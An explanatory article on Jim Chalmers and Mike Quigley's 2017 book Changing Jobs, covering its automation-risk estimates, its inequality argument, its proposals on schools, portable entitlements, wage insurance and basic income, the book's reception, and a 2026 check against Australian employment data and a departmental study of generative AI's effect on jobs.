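# Changing Jobs (2017): Jim Chalmers and Mike Quigley on automation, AI and the fair go

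## What is Changing Jobs, and what does it say machines will do to work?

*Changing Jobs: The Fair Go in the New Machine Age* is a short book about technology, work and inequality in Australia by the politician Jim Chalmers and the engineer Mike Quigley. Black Inc. published it on 25 September 2017 in Redback, a series of brief books on public questions. The "fair go" is an Australian expression for the principle that everyone should get a reasonable chance and a decent share. Chalmers and Quigley fear that artificial intelligence and automation will weaken this principle unless governments act. The book's seven chapters, 208 pages in all, cover the history of technology, then jobs and inequality, and finally 33 proposals for change.

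When the book was published, Chalmers was finance spokesman for the Australian Labor Party, which was in opposition; he has been Treasurer since 2022. Quigley was the first chief executive of the company behind Australia's National Broadband Network, from 2009 to 2013, according to TelSoc's *New book by Mike Quigley and Jim Chalmers* (2017), a notice from a telecommunications society. The idea for the book came up at a meeting of the Courtyard Group, a circle of economists, academics and other progressives who met occasionally in Sydney and Melbourne to sketch a centre-left programme. In the *2017 John Button Lecture*, given two weeks after publication, Chalmers said that Quigley could have written the book without him but not the other way round. The two gave their proceeds to four schools in Chalmers's electorate, for activities such as a robotics program and a code club.

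In the preface, Chalmers and Quigley describe three paths a government could take. It could let technology rip and trust that the gains will eventually reach everybody, a belief they call technological trickle-down and reject. It could try to hold the machines back, which they think is neither possible nor desirable. Or it could accept the technology and intervene so that more people share in the gains. The preface doesn't link these paths to political parties, but Chalmers did when he spoke to The Constant Investor (2017), a podcast whose host, Alan Kohler, had endorsed the book on its cover. He tied the let-it-rip path to the then prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, and the holding-back path to One Nation, a right-wing populist party. Kohler objected that the book itself was not political, and Chalmers more or less agreed.

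Chalmers and Quigley's case against waiting rests partly on history. A later chapter tells the story of Elizabeth Bentley, who gave evidence to a British parliamentary inquiry and had worked sixteen-hour days at the age of six. The Industrial Revolution did not leave Britain short of work, but the work did people a great deal of harm until, as Chalmers told Kohler, government caught up with regulation. This history is a good reason to doubt trickle-down, but it is less useful for predicting which jobs machines will take next. For that, Chalmers and Quigley have to argue that the present is unlike the past.

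### The seventh revolution

Chalmers counts six earlier revolutions in work: the agricultural revolution of about 12,000 years ago, the scientific revolution, the British agricultural revolution, the Industrial Revolution, electrification, and the spread of computers from the mid-twentieth century. He told RN (2017), the ABC's national talk network, that all six replaced human effort, while the seventh replaces traits people regard as their own, "things like thinking and problem solving and learning".

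Computing power, data and algorithms together let machines do tasks without being given explicit rules. A conventional program follows written rules, so it can do only what somebody knows how to spell out. A learning algorithm works from examples instead, and it improves with more examples and faster processors. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne (2013) point out in *The Future of Employment* that human experts translate United Nations documents into six languages, which gave Google a huge stock of matched texts for machine translation. Its engineers could score the algorithm's output against the human version and improve it without having to write out the rules of each language.

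Chalmers's contrast between effort and thought is a little too simple, though. By 2017, computers had been taking over routine thinking for decades, including adding up, filing and checking one list against another. Frey and Osborne's distinction between routine and non-routine work is better. In their account, machine learning extends automation to non-routine work, such as driving or sifting legal documents, wherever there is enough data to learn from. The distinction matters for the book because its best Australian evidence concerns the older automation of routine work.

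The first example in Changing Jobs is Duolingo, a free language-learning app that Quigley used. Learners practise by translating pieces of text, and the combined attempts of many learners could match the work of a professional. The app therefore gives anybody with a phone a free language course, but it also threatens the income of professional translators. Chalmers came back to translators in several interviews, because most people would have thought such skilled work was safe. Duolingo is a slightly odd example of machines replacing thought, since the learners still do the translating and the software only hands out the text and combines their answers. But it fits the claim Chalmers and Quigley care about most, that a technology can be good for nearly everyone who uses it and still take away somebody's income.

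### From under 5 per cent to 47

In his lecture, Chalmers compared five estimates of how many jobs could be lost to automation and joked that newspaper horoscopes disagree less. Frey and Osborne put 47 per cent of American jobs at risk. A similar study gave 35 per cent for Britain, and Hugh Durrant-Whyte and colleagues, who applied Frey and Osborne's method to Australian jobs, arrived at 40 per cent. The estimate for 21 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, was 9 per cent. The McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, thought machines could fully automate less than 5 per cent of jobs.

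In these studies, a job is "at risk" if the researchers judge that it could technically be automated. The term does not mean that the job will disappear, let alone that people will be unemployed. Chalmers kept to this wording in the lecture but not always on air. He told RN that the predictions ran up to 47 per cent of today's jobs "disappearing", which Frey and Osborne had not predicted.

Frey and Osborne began with 702 American occupations and a government database that describes the tasks and skills of each. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they hand-labelled the 70 occupations they felt surest about, giving a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of the tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise. They then picked nine traits that reflect what machines do badly, including finger dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others. Using a statistical model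 fitted to the traits and labels, they estimated the probability of automation for all 702 occupations. They classed anything above 70 per cent as high risk, and 47 per cent of American employees worked in high-risk occupations.

They also tested the model by training it on half of the hand-labelled occupations and having it predict the other half. It scored nearly 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. That is a respectable result, but it only shows that the labels were consistent with the nine traits, not that they were right.

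The 9 per cent comes from Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*. They objected that machines take over tasks, and that people with the same job title often do quite different ones. For example, Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping a 98 per cent chance of automation and retail sales 92 per cent. Both are above the threshold, so among 100 bookkeeping clerks and 100 shop assistants, all 200 jobs would count as at risk. But going by what such workers report doing, only 24 of the clerks and 4 of the shop assistants could do their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face dealings, which are hard to hand to a machine. Counting only those workers cuts the number at risk from 200 to 28, or 14 per cent.

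Arntz and colleagues matched Frey and Osborne's automation scores to American workers in an OECD survey that asks adults about their tasks at work. They estimated how the scores varied with those tasks and with characteristics such as education and pay, then used the result to give every worker in the survey an individual score. In the United States, 9 per cent of workers scored 70 per cent or more, compared with 47 per cent in Frey and Osborne's estimate. Across the 21 countries, the share ranged from 6 per cent in Korea and Estonia to 12 per cent in Germany and Austria.

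The two studies have more in common than the gap between 9 and 47 suggests. Arntz and colleagues reused the existing scores rather than reassessing what machines can do, but spread them out according to what each worker does. Most jobs originally scored very high or very low, whereas far more fall in between after this adjustment. Only scores of 70 and up count towards the headline figure, so a worker who moves from 95 to 65 drops out of the count even though the job still isn't safe. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how many jobs a machine could take over more or less whole, but it is little help in estimating how many would change a lot. The three high numbers come from one method applied to different countries, so they don't corroborate one another. Some of the spread in the estimates, which Chalmers presented as experts disagreeing about the future, comes from differences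 in what they chose to count.

Arntz and colleagues also warn against reading even their 9 per cent as job losses. Firms adopt machines slowly, for legal and economic reasons as well as technical ones. Workers switch to other tasks when a machine arrives, and new technology creates demand and jobs elsewhere. Arntz and colleagues instead expected rising inequality and a heavy need for retraining, and Chalmers and Quigley take a similar view.

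### How machines could widen the gap

Chalmers explained most concisely on RN how technology leads to inequality. Machines take over middle-paid jobs, which economists call job polarisation and Chalmers and Quigley call hollowing out. The people who held those jobs then compete for lower-paid ones that haven't been automated, such as barista, hairdresser or gardener, which holds down wages in those jobs. The skills they would need for better-paid jobs may be expensive or hard to get. Meanwhile, bargaining power shifts to whoever owns "the robots and the intelligence", because an employer who could automate a job is in a stronger position when negotiating its pay. Chalmers added that technology may reduce inequality between countries while increasing it within them.

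The evidence for the start of this chain is a table on page 41, with data from Coelli and Borland, two economists at the University of Melbourne. Kohler, citing it on air, said that middle-paid occupations had declined by 19 per cent between 1966 and 2011 while the highest-paid rose by 17. *Job Polarisation and Earnings Inequality in Australia* (2015), the original source, shows that these figures are percentage-point changes in shares of all employment: the middle-paid share fell by 19.2 points, the highest-paid share rose by 17.0, and the lowest-paid share rose by 2.2.

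Machine operators and labourers made up 24.8 per cent of Australian workers in 1966 and 12.4 per cent in 2011. Their share fell by 12.4 percentage points, which is half of what it was in 1966. A fall in percentage points is always a bigger number when expressed as a percentage of the starting share, so anyone who hears "19 per cent" will underestimate how far the middle shrank. However, a falling share need not mean fewer jobs, because total employment can grow at the same time.

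The table supports the claim that the middle shrank, but it gives less support to the next claim, that displaced workers move down. The middle lost 19.2 points, and 17.0 of them went to the top. When Coelli and Borland ranked occupations in ways better suited to Australia, the share of low-skilled jobs even fell slightly. But shares don't track individual workers. A laid-off machinist may well have ended up driving a delivery van while a new graduate took the extra job at the top, and the table would look the same. Coelli and Borland's earnings data are more relevant. Pay grew more slowly in the lowest-paid occupations than in the rest, both from 1986 to 1995 and from 1996 to 2006, and they think a larger supply of workers may have contributed to the growth of low-paid jobs. Changes in the mix of jobs and in what each occupation paid together account for about half of the rise in earnings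 inequality among men, which supports the argument in Changing Jobs that changes in the job mix contribute to inequality.

The timing fits Chalmers and Quigley's argument less well. Chalmers called hollowing out "another new phenomenon" when he discussed the table with The Constant Investor, but Coelli and Borland found it mainly in the 1980s and 1990s. In the 1970s and 2000s, Australian jobs mostly shifted towards higher-skilled work. Hollowing out also mostly affected men, since women's jobs shifted fairly steadily towards higher skill. Kohler wondered whether globalisation was the real cause, and Chalmers agreed it was an important factor. Coelli and Borland allow for some effect from offshoring but put more weight on routine work. They scored each occupation by how much of its work was routine rather than manual or abstract, and found that an occupation one standard deviation more routine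 than another had employment growth about one percentage point a year lower. This evidence concerns ordinary computers and ends in 2011. It supports the view that automation can hollow out a labour market, but whether learning algorithms would do the same was still a guess in 2017.

The forecasting studies don't quite support that guess. Arntz and colleagues, like Frey and Osborne, find the highest risk among low-skilled workers, and Frey and Osborne expected robots to move gradually into the low-wage service jobs where most American job growth had taken place. If they were right, the jobs Chalmers thought displaced translators could fall back on were also under threat. The result could be just as unequal, or more so, but different people would be hit first, and a government planning to help them would need to know who they are.

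Chalmers supported his points about the cost of skills and the shift in bargaining power with reasoning more than data. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales who was on the same RN program, added on skills that some people who lose a job to a machine never start another career. He said gig workers, who do piecework through online platforms, may have neither the time nor the money to retrain.

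Chalmers and Quigley are cautious because so much is unsettled, but they think a change in the mix of jobs is more likely than a collapse in their number. On the day the book came out, Chalmers told 2CC (2017), a Canberra radio station, that "all jobs will change". His example was airline pilots, whose work the autopilot has transformed without replacing them. This is augmentation, the use of a machine to help a worker do a job, and he expected a lot of it, especially in jobs that call for dexterity, creativity or warmth. In the lecture he noted that each earlier revolution had created more jobs than it destroyed, but he did not assume this one would do the same, because it might be faster and more unsettling.

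Chalmers and Quigley therefore favour measures that should help whichever forecast proves right, and they think most of their proposals meet this standard. In the lecture, Chalmers gave the example of needs-based school funding. He argued that it would reduce inequality caused by technology and that governments should provide it anyway.

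## What did the authors propose, and how did critics respond?

Chalmers and Quigley made 33 proposals, 20 for governments and 13 for schools and individuals. When Tom Connell of Sky News (2017) asked which were ready, Chalmers named minimum standards for gig workers, lifelong learning, early teaching about technology, and needs-based school funding. He said Labor had almost fully developed these, while other proposals were sketches for later. Most of the book's more unusual ideas were among the sketches.

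### Schools and training

The school proposals respond partly to a decline in mathematics. Chalmers told Steve Austin of ABC 612 Brisbane (2017) that one in five high-school students took no maths and more than half took only elementary maths. He added that twice as many boys as girls took maths, but he probably meant the harder courses. If four-fifths of students take maths, and there are about as many girls as boys, boys can outnumber girls by five to three at most, so the two-to-one ratio can't be right for maths as a whole.

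In his lecture, Chalmers proposed training and mentoring more teachers of science, technology, engineering and maths, and helping children early, especially in poorer communities. He also wanted schools to teach computational thinking, roughly the skill of breaking a problem into steps a computer could follow. According to Basic Income News, a site that covers the basic income movement, the book also recommends compulsory programming and robotics. Chalmers had already written about coding in *Kids Should Code* (2014), where he and Tim Watts, another Labor MP, described primary pupils who spent Wednesday lunchtimes learning to code in the library. Compulsory lessons would also reach children who aren't already keen on coding, whom a lunchtime club mostly doesn't attract.

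It is less clear that these measures would persuade older students to choose maths. Chalmers told Austin that students worry a hard subject will lower their final grade, and that many university courses don't require maths. Better teaching may make maths less daunting, but universities would have to change their entry rules to give students a stronger reason to take it.

For adults, Chalmers's model was SkillsFuture, a Singaporean scheme that encourages people to keep updating their skills at work. It focuses on what employers expect to need in three to five years, which is easier to judge than the ten or twenty years covered by the automation forecasts. But training at work does little for gig workers, who often have no employer to arrange it. Chalmers also wanted job programs to consider people's skills as well as their past occupations. A displaced translator, for example, might never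 find another translating job but could still write well in two languages.

### Entitlements that follow the worker

Chalmers called minimum standards for gig workers "a pretty easy one to conceive of". Portable entitlements need more design. These are leave, retirement savings and insurance that move with a worker between employers or platforms. At the time, employers did not have to pay superannuation, Australia's compulsory retirement saving, for an employee who earned less than $450 a month from them. Somebody who earned $400 a month from each of three employers could therefore make $1,200 a month and get no superannuation.

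Chalmers explained the book's alternative in *Launch of 'Super Ideas' report* (2018), a speech about retirement savings. Each company would contribute to a central account in proportion to the work it used, and the account would also cover sick leave, annual leave and insurance. If a driver worked twenty hours a week for one platform and ten for another, the first would pay two-thirds of the contributions and the second a third.

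Connell asked whether such a scheme would need a levy. Chalmers said he and Quigley weren't ready to recommend one and hadn't decided whether unions, a third party or the workers themselves should manage the accounts. But if the contributions are compulsory, they amount to a levy. The platforms would have to absorb the cost, raise prices for customers or lower workers' pay.

The proposal for cooperative platforms is vaguer. Chalmers wanted people who supply the work or information behind a platform to share in the wealth it creates. He told Austin that nothing prevents them from setting up their own platforms, and he also suggested putting workers on the boards of technology companies. But a cooperative that builds an app still has to attract enough drivers and passengers to compete with Uber, and any policy to encourage cooperatives would have to deal with that problem.

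### Smoothing the fall in income

Chalmers expected today's school leavers to have about 17 employers and five careers, so he wanted social security to do more for people between jobs. His main idea was income smoothing, which limits how far a person's income falls between jobs or after a move to a worse-paid one. *The financial cost of job loss in Australia*, published by the Reserve Bank, reports that workers' real earnings are about a third lower on average in the year they lose a job, and take at least four years to recover.

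Wage insurance is a form of income smoothing that pays part of the earnings a displaced worker has lost. Suppose a worker loses an $80,000 job and takes another at $50,000. If the scheme covers half of the $30,000 gap, it pays $15,000 a year and brings the worker's income to $65,000. If the worker then finds a job at $60,000, the payment falls to $10,000 and total income rises to $70,000.

This design encourages people to accept a worse-paid job rather than wait for one like their last. But it weakens the reward for moving up again, because the worker keeps only half of each pay rise. It also gives nothing to a person who can't find work. In the lecture, Chalmers left open whether government would supplement pay directly or encourage workers to buy insurance. If workers bought their own, those who expect to lose their jobs would have the most reason to do so, and their claims would push up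 the price.

Chalmers also wanted government to use its data "for good, not evil", to direct help to people and not only to punish them. Basic Income News reports that Chalmers and Quigley hoped to predict a household's problems before they emerged, and points out that this would mean close surveillance of work patterns, hours and wages. Income smoothing requires some of this surveillance anyway, since an agency can't make up part of a loss without knowing what a person earned before and after. It is harder to decide what else the agency may do with the information.

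Chalmers and Quigley also proposed changing what people must do in return for benefits. *Income support receipt and spending backgrounder* (2016), by ACOSS, the peak body for Australian charities, says recipients had to apply for up to 20 jobs a month and, in some cases, take part in Work for the Dole. Chalmers proposed that, particularly for older displaced workers, volunteering, mentoring and caring should count towards the requirements. He also wanted technology to help people with disabilities work more if they wished.

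### The case against a basic income

Chalmers and Quigley first advise governments not to introduce a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment of the same amount to everyone without a means test or a work test. They object that it would give a chief executive as much as a single mother struggling to feed her family. They also don't want to give up a welfare system they call the best-targeted in the world. In interviews, Chalmers also objected to the cost, telling ABC News Breakfast (2017) that giving everybody $10,000 would cost "more than twice the current social security budget".

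The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Australian Demographic Statistics, Jun 2017* (2017) put the population at 24,598,900, so the payment would cost $246 billion a year. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's *Welfare in Australia* shows $115 billion in cash payments in 2015–16, including unemployment benefits, so the basic income would cost 2.1 times as much. The federal budget's social security and welfare category also includes services such as aged care and disability support. Parliament of Australia's *Welfare expenditure* puts this wider total at about $162.6 billion for 2017–18, and the basic income would cost 1.5 times that.

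Chalmers's claim holds for cash payments but not for the whole welfare budget, and only if children also receive the full $10,000. Twice the cash payments is $230 billion, enough to pay $10,000 each to 23 million people. The claim would be false if more than 1.6 million people were left out, and Australia had several million children. Don Arthur (2016), who surveyed basic income proposals for the Parliamentary Library, defines a UBI as a payment to adults, though he notes that some proposals include children.

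A bigger problem is that Chalmers objects to both the full $246 billion cost and the loss of targeted benefits, when no single scheme would have both. If a basic income replaced the existing cash payments, the $115 billion spent on them would help to pay for it, and the extra cost would be $131 billion. If it came on top of them, the full $246 billion would be new spending, but nobody would lose a targeted benefit.

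Replacing existing welfare payments with a flat payment to everyone would hurt many people. In an April 2017 speech, Andrew Leigh, a Labor colleague whom Chalmers and Quigley cite on this point, estimated that existing cash spending would fund a payment of about $6,000 a person, when a single age pensioner was receiving $23,000. That would leave millionaires better off and pensioners in poverty. The Australian Government spent $61.8 billion on assistance to the aged in 2016–17, compared with $11.0 billion for the unemployed and the sick, according to its *Expenses by Function and Sub-Function*.

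Leigh went too far, though, when he said a flat payment has no effect on inequality. He was using the Gini index, on which 0 means everyone has the same income and 100 means one person has it all. If two people have incomes of $20,000 and $80,000, giving each of them $10,000 lowers the index from 30 to 25, because the payment is a larger share of the poorer person's income. A flat payment therefore reduces inequality, but by less than the same money targeted at people on low incomes.

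Basic Income News replied that the chief executive comparison leaves out tax. The millionaire receives the payment but pays more than that in tax towards everybody else's. Arthur quotes an example from the economist Milton Friedman. If a basic income of $1,000 comes with a 20 per cent tax on all earnings, a person who earns $5,000 breaks even. If the payment is $10,000, the break-even point is $50,000. A single mother who earns $20,000 then pays $4,000 in tax and ends up $6,000 ahead, while a chief executive who earns $500,000 pays $100,000 and ends up $90,000 behind.

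Peter Gerrand also argued that tax could recover the payment from people who didn't need it. In *Preparing the next generation for the Machine Age* (2017), his review of the book for a telecommunications journal, he claimed that a fair tax system would bring the net cost below the existing welfare bill. That is optimistic, because with a $10,000 payment, the tax office would have to recover more than half of the $246 billion cost just to match what cash benefits cost. In Gerrand's example, a person on $100,000 gives back 51 per cent of the payment. Most people have much lower incomes, so the highest earners would have to give back far more than they received.

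The chief executive comparison is therefore a weak argument against a basic income that comes with higher taxes on the well-off. The size of those taxes is a stronger argument. Leigh calculated that a payment as large as the single age pension would need extra taxes of around 23 per cent of GDP. Many people would get much of that money back, but the tax rates would still be very high.

Gerrand also thought Chalmers and Quigley should have waited for the results of a trial in Finland. From January 2017, 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people received €560 a month for two years and kept it even if they found work. Kela, the Finnish benefits agency, released the final results in May 2020. Between November 2017 and October 2018, recipients worked 78 days on average, six more than the comparison group. Finland had meanwhile tightened its unemployment rules, so the payment may not explain all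 of the difference. Recipients also rated their satisfaction with life at 7.3 out of 10, against 6.8 in the comparison group, though fewer than a third of them answered the survey.

These results should ease the fear that unconditional money makes unemployed people give up on work. But Chalmers's case rested on cost and inequality, and the trial could not test either, because it paid only people who were already unemployed and Finland did not raise taxes to fund it.

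### Why no robot tax?

Chalmers and Quigley were more sympathetic to a robot tax but did not recommend it either. The economist Robert Shiller had suggested taxing robots to fund training. Fran Kelly of ABC RN Breakfast (2017) asked Chalmers about Bill Gates's version, in which a robot that replaces a worker on $50,000 would be taxed at the same level. Chalmers told The Constant Investor that the idea was powerful but not yet rigorous or detailed enough for Australia to adopt.

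Their caution seems sensible, because it is hard to say what such a tax would apply to. No particular copy of Duolingo, for example, replaces a particular translator. A tax on factory robots would not cover the app, and a tax on all software would also cover programs that help people do their jobs.

### Reviews and reception

The book had a friendly reception but seems to have drawn few reviews. Most of the coverage was interviews with Chalmers or reports of what he said. In a solicited cover endorsement, Alan Kohler wrote that it was the first book he had read to bring these global changes home to Australia. SBS News' *Labor seeks solutions in age of machines* carried a news agency's summary of the lecture, with no response from critics. The Guardian reported that Chalmers had ridiculed basic income, but he told Austin that he neither ridiculed nor hated it.

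Austin himself complained that the book read "a little bit like a conservative book". He thought Chalmers and Quigley were applying old Labor ideas about job security to a world that young people might prefer. He played a recording of Scott Millar, a 17-year-old who had started a hologram company and looked forward to having several professions. Chalmers replied that the book was very progressive and that few people had Millar's opportunities. Austin was right that restoring security is an old aim, as Chalmers partly conceded, but portable entitlements would give a freelancer like Millar some security without a permanent job.

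Chris Saliba, in a short bookshop review, praised the analysis as "tempered and sensible" and the recommendations as "none too radical". He also asked what happens if a person retrains and the new skill becomes obsolete too. Under SkillsFuture, that person would train again, but this is easier for people with a steady income.

Gerrand, whose journal is published by a society that had given Quigley a medal, wrote the most detailed review. He praised both authors and supported their recommendations "as far as they go", but thought they underestimated the disruption ahead. He warned that real unemployment could reach 25 per cent within twenty years.

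Gerrand reached 25 per cent by starting with official unemployment of 5.6 per cent and roughly doubling it, to 10 per cent, to include people whose work didn't pay enough to live on. He then added 35 per cent for jobs lost to automation and subtracted 20 per cent for people who would find new kinds of work. The 35 per cent is the British estimate of jobs at risk, but he treated all of them as lost. He gave no evidence for the 20 per cent. If we replace the 35 per cent with the OECD estimate of 9 per cent, his sum gives unemployment of minus 1 per cent. This impossible result arises because he kept the number of people who find new work fixed, however many lose their jobs.

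His broader point about risk doesn't depend on this sum. Chalmers described to Kelly a "no regrets" approach of choosing measures that help under any forecast. This works well for schools, but it tends to exclude measures that would be needed only if work became scarce. A government can plan for mass unemployment even if it thinks it unlikely.

Gerrand made a stronger case that Chalmers and Quigley were complacent about benefits. A system can direct its money to the poorest people and still give them too little. He quoted figures from Peter Whiteford, whose research Chalmers and Quigley had used to show how well Australia targets its payments. Social security came to 12 per cent of average household income in Australia, compared with about 22 per cent across the OECD. ACOSS likewise described Australian spending as the most targeted in the OECD and low by international standards. Basic Income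 News mentions stronger unemployment benefits among the book's ideas, so Chalmers and Quigley may not have ignored the problem entirely. But wage insurance would not help someone already living on a low benefit.

Gerrand also thought Chalmers and Quigley had neglected life outside paid work. They wrote that "welfare without work doesn't guarantee happiness", and he answered that many retired people learn, volunteer and contribute a great deal on a pension. He wanted schools to prepare children for that kind of life too. Chalmers did talk about volunteering and caring, but mainly as options for people who couldn't find a place in the new economy. As Arthur recounts, a taskforce set up by his party, Labor, in 1979 had gone further, proposing a guaranteed income and a definition of work that included study and domestic work. Labor returned to government in 1983 and did not pursue the guaranteed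 income.

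## How well have its claims about jobs held up?

Chalmers and Quigley reported many forecasts of jobs at risk but made few of their own. They expected the mix of jobs to change more than the number, with middle-paid workers losing out. Nine years later, the claim about the number of jobs is fairly easy to check, but the claims about who gains and who loses are harder, partly because the AI now spreading through offices is a different technology from the one behind the earlier decline in middle-paid jobs.

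### The number of jobs

In October 2017, the month after the book came out, 12,297,100 Australians had jobs and unemployment was 5.4 per cent, according to FXStreet's *Australia employment rate drops to 5.4% in October, job growth slows* (2017). In October 2026, 14,738,600 had jobs, according to EconoTimes' *Australian Employment Falls 43,500 While Trend Employment Adds 7,200* (2026). That is a rise of 2.4 million, or almost 20 per cent.

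Population growth accounts for much, but not all, of the rise. Going by the 2017 figures, about 61.6 per cent of people aged 15 and over were working. By October 2026 the share was 63.3 per cent and unemployment was 4.9 per cent, according to the ABS's *Unemployment rate rises to 4.9%* (2026).

The 2015 Australian forecast that Chalmers quoted put 40 per cent of jobs at high risk within 10 to 15 years. Forty per cent of the 2017 total is 4.9 million jobs. If all of those had disappeared, employers would have had to create 7.4 million others to reach the 2026 total. Job losses and gains on that scale should show up as a rapid change in the mix of occupations.

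The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations looked for such a change in *AI and employment in Australia* (2026). It calculated the share of workers who would have to switch occupations each quarter to restore the previous quarter's mix. That share averaged 5.2 per cent in the decade before COVID, reached 5.9 per cent in November 2022 and fell to 5.5 per cent in February 2026. Much of this is probably sampling error and people moving back and forth between occupations, since a lasting shift of 5 per cent every quarter would transform the labour market within a few years. But if machines were rapidly eliminating some occupations, the share should have risen after November 2022 rather than fallen.

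None of this strictly refutes the 40 per cent estimate, because a job "at risk" is only one that a machine could technically do. But a forecast that employment figures can't disprove is of limited use to a government deciding how many people to retrain. Coelli and Borland, whose table the book used to show hollowing out, argued in 2019 against relying on Frey and Osborne's predictions. DEWR also cites their later finding that higher productivity and new tasks, which the forecasting method doesn't count, have consistently made up for the work that technology displaced in Australia.

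Chalmers and Quigley were right to doubt that the number of jobs would collapse, and unemployment is far below the 25 per cent that Gerrand warned of. Their view that the mix of jobs would change dramatically has less support so far.

The latest figures are more worrying than those for most of 2026. Unemployment averaged 4.2 per cent in the three months to February but reached 4.9 per cent in October, the highest rate since October 2021. Employment fell by about 44,000 in October, after a fall of 39,000 that the Bureau of Statistics reported in *Unemployment rate at 4.7% in September* (2026).

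Youth unemployment rose from 9.7 per cent in February to 11.3 per cent in October. The gap between the youth rate and the overall rate widened from 5.5 to 6.4 percentage points, close to its pre-COVID average of 6.7. Economists watch young workers for early effects of AI because firms usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, and language models can replace textbook knowledge more easily than practical experience. But young people also suffer first in an ordinary slowdown, so the rise doesn't show that AI is the cause.

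### The department's study of AI

DEWR's study tests more directly whether AI has reduced employment. It examines whether jobs have grown more slowly since ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 in the occupations that generative AI could most easily automate. Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, had scored each occupation's exposure to such automation on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores range from 0.10 to 0.81, with filing clerks, keyboard operators and telemarketers near the top and domestic cleaners near the bottom.

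DEWR sorted the occupations into fifths by exposure. From November 2022 to February 2026, employment grew by 5.6 per cent in the most exposed fifth and 9.5 per cent in the least exposed. The most exposed fifth accounts for 27 per cent of all employment, so if it had kept pace with the least exposed, Australia would have roughly 150,000 more jobs, an increase of about 1 per cent.

Employment growth in the most exposed fifth has stalled since the beginning of 2024, but its occupations have fared very differently from one another. Australia had 199,000 software and applications programmers in February 2026, 25 per cent more than in November 2022. It had fewer call-centre workers but slightly more telemarketers, although telemarketing had been declining for years.

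A comparison of fifths can't separate the effects of AI from older trends. Many exposed jobs are clerical, and clerical work was shrinking long before ChatGPT. DEWR therefore built a statistical model of 355 occupations, using quarterly data from February 2015 to February 2026, to test whether the relationship between exposure and employment growth had changed. For example, if a highly exposed occupation grew 1 percentage point a year more slowly than average before ChatGPT and still does, the estimated change is zero. If it now lags by 1.6 points, the estimated change is the additional 0.6 points.

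The actual estimate is about that size. For an occupation one standard deviation above average exposure, employment growth slowed by about 0.14 percentage points a quarter, or nearly 0.6 a year. By February 2026, such an occupation had about 98,000 workers for every 100,000 implied by the earlier trend, a gap of about 2 per cent. Its employment may still have grown, and the 2 per cent doesn't apply to every exposed occupation.

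DEWR then varied the model to check whether the result held. Each p-value below is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if there were no real relationship. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Version of the model | Estimate for more exposed occupations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Start the later period a year after ChatGPT | More negative than the main result | 0.0046 |
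| Leave out the COVID period | Negative but smaller | 0.14 |
| Make both changes | About the same as the main result | 0.042 |
| Use an American measure of general AI exposure | Negative but smaller | 0.25 |
| Use a measure of how people use Anthropic's Claude models | Close to zero | 0.95 |
| Count hours worked instead of people | About the same as the main result | 0.068 |
| Count job advertisements instead of people | Positive | 0.092 |

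The result is stronger when the model allows a year for employers to react, as expected if firms need time to adopt AI and change their staffing. When quarters are analysed individually, only one of the 31 before ChatGPT has a significant relationship, compared with six of the 13 afterwards, all six negative. The finding also does not depend on a handful of occupations. When DEWR repeated the analysis on 1,000 random resamplings of the occupations, just over 95 per cent of the estimates were negative.

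The results with other exposure measures are more damaging. If AI were already replacing many workers, one might expect job losses to be greatest where people use it most, but the measure based on Claude shows almost no such pattern. However, people may use AI most in jobs where it helps them rather than replaces them. Jobs and Skills Australia designed its scores for Australian occupations and for automation, which is a reason to prefer them. Still, a finding that appears with only one of three measures is weak evidence.

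DEWR calls its result tentative and a reason to keep monitoring, which seems right. The study shows no large loss of jobs to AI by February 2026, but it can't rule out a small one. It also has no data on which firms used AI. A small effect could mean that few firms had adopted it seriously, that the models weren't good enough, or that new work had offset the losses.

Limited adoption is probably part of the explanation. Two-thirds of Australian businesses say they use AI in some form, but fewer than 10 per cent call their use significant, according to a Treasury paper that Michelle Grattan describes in Switzer's *Can AI fix Australia’s productivity flatline?*. The Reserve Bank's *Technology Investment and AI* (2025) surveyed more than 100 medium and large firms, which expected their technology investments, particularly in AI, to save labour over the long term. DEWR's figures mostly describe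 an economy in which firms have not yet made those savings.

### Is AI squeezing the middle?

The same Treasury paper, which Chalmers received around the start of September 2026, says AI has had limited effects on the labour market so far but that the eventual effects are likely to be "profound". It predicts that AI will differ from earlier technologies, which mostly automated physical and routine work, because AI could take over a significant share of the non-routine thinking that highly skilled people do.

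This fits Chalmers's claim that machines would replace thinking better than it fits his account of inequality, which relied on the hollowing out of mid-level jobs. If AI can do much of the work at the top as well as in the middle, a displaced analyst may compete with the office manager for a job. Pay differences among workers might then narrow, while the owners of the AI take a larger share of income. That would fit Chalmers's warning about the machines' owners, but better training for mid-level workers would do less to reduce the inequality.

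AI reaches further into skilled work than earlier machines did, but routine office work is still the easiest to automate, so clerks remain more exposed than professionals. On the Jobs and Skills Australia scores, routine cognitive jobs such as receptionist average 0.56, and non-routine cognitive jobs such as manager or economist average 0.39. Manual jobs score lower, at 0.26 for non-routine work and 0.23 for routine work.

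DEWR found that routine cognitive work fell from about 23.5 per cent of employment in February 2015 to around 20 per cent in February 2026. Much of this work is in middle-paid office jobs, so its decline gives some support to the claim that middle-paid work would keep shrinking after 2017. The arrival of ChatGPT made no visible difference to the trend, so the figures don't support the idea that generative AI is the cause.

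The people at risk have changed too. The earlier hollowing out mostly affected men, but in the occupations most exposed to generative AI, 56 per cent of workers are women, compared with 31 per cent in the least exposed. Education is a less reliable guide to exposure. Almost 44 per cent of workers in the most exposed fifth have a degree, compared with 15 per cent in the least exposed fifth. But the share is highest, at 58 per cent, in the middle fifth, which includes nurses, teachers and solicitors.

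Chalmers did better on the jobs he thought displaced workers would fall back on. Gardeners are in the least exposed fifth and baristas in the second least exposed. Frey and Osborne had expected robots to move into low-wage service work, but generative AI can't do manual tasks like weeding or carrying trays. Low-paid jobs aren't always safe, though, since checkout operators are in the most exposed fifth.

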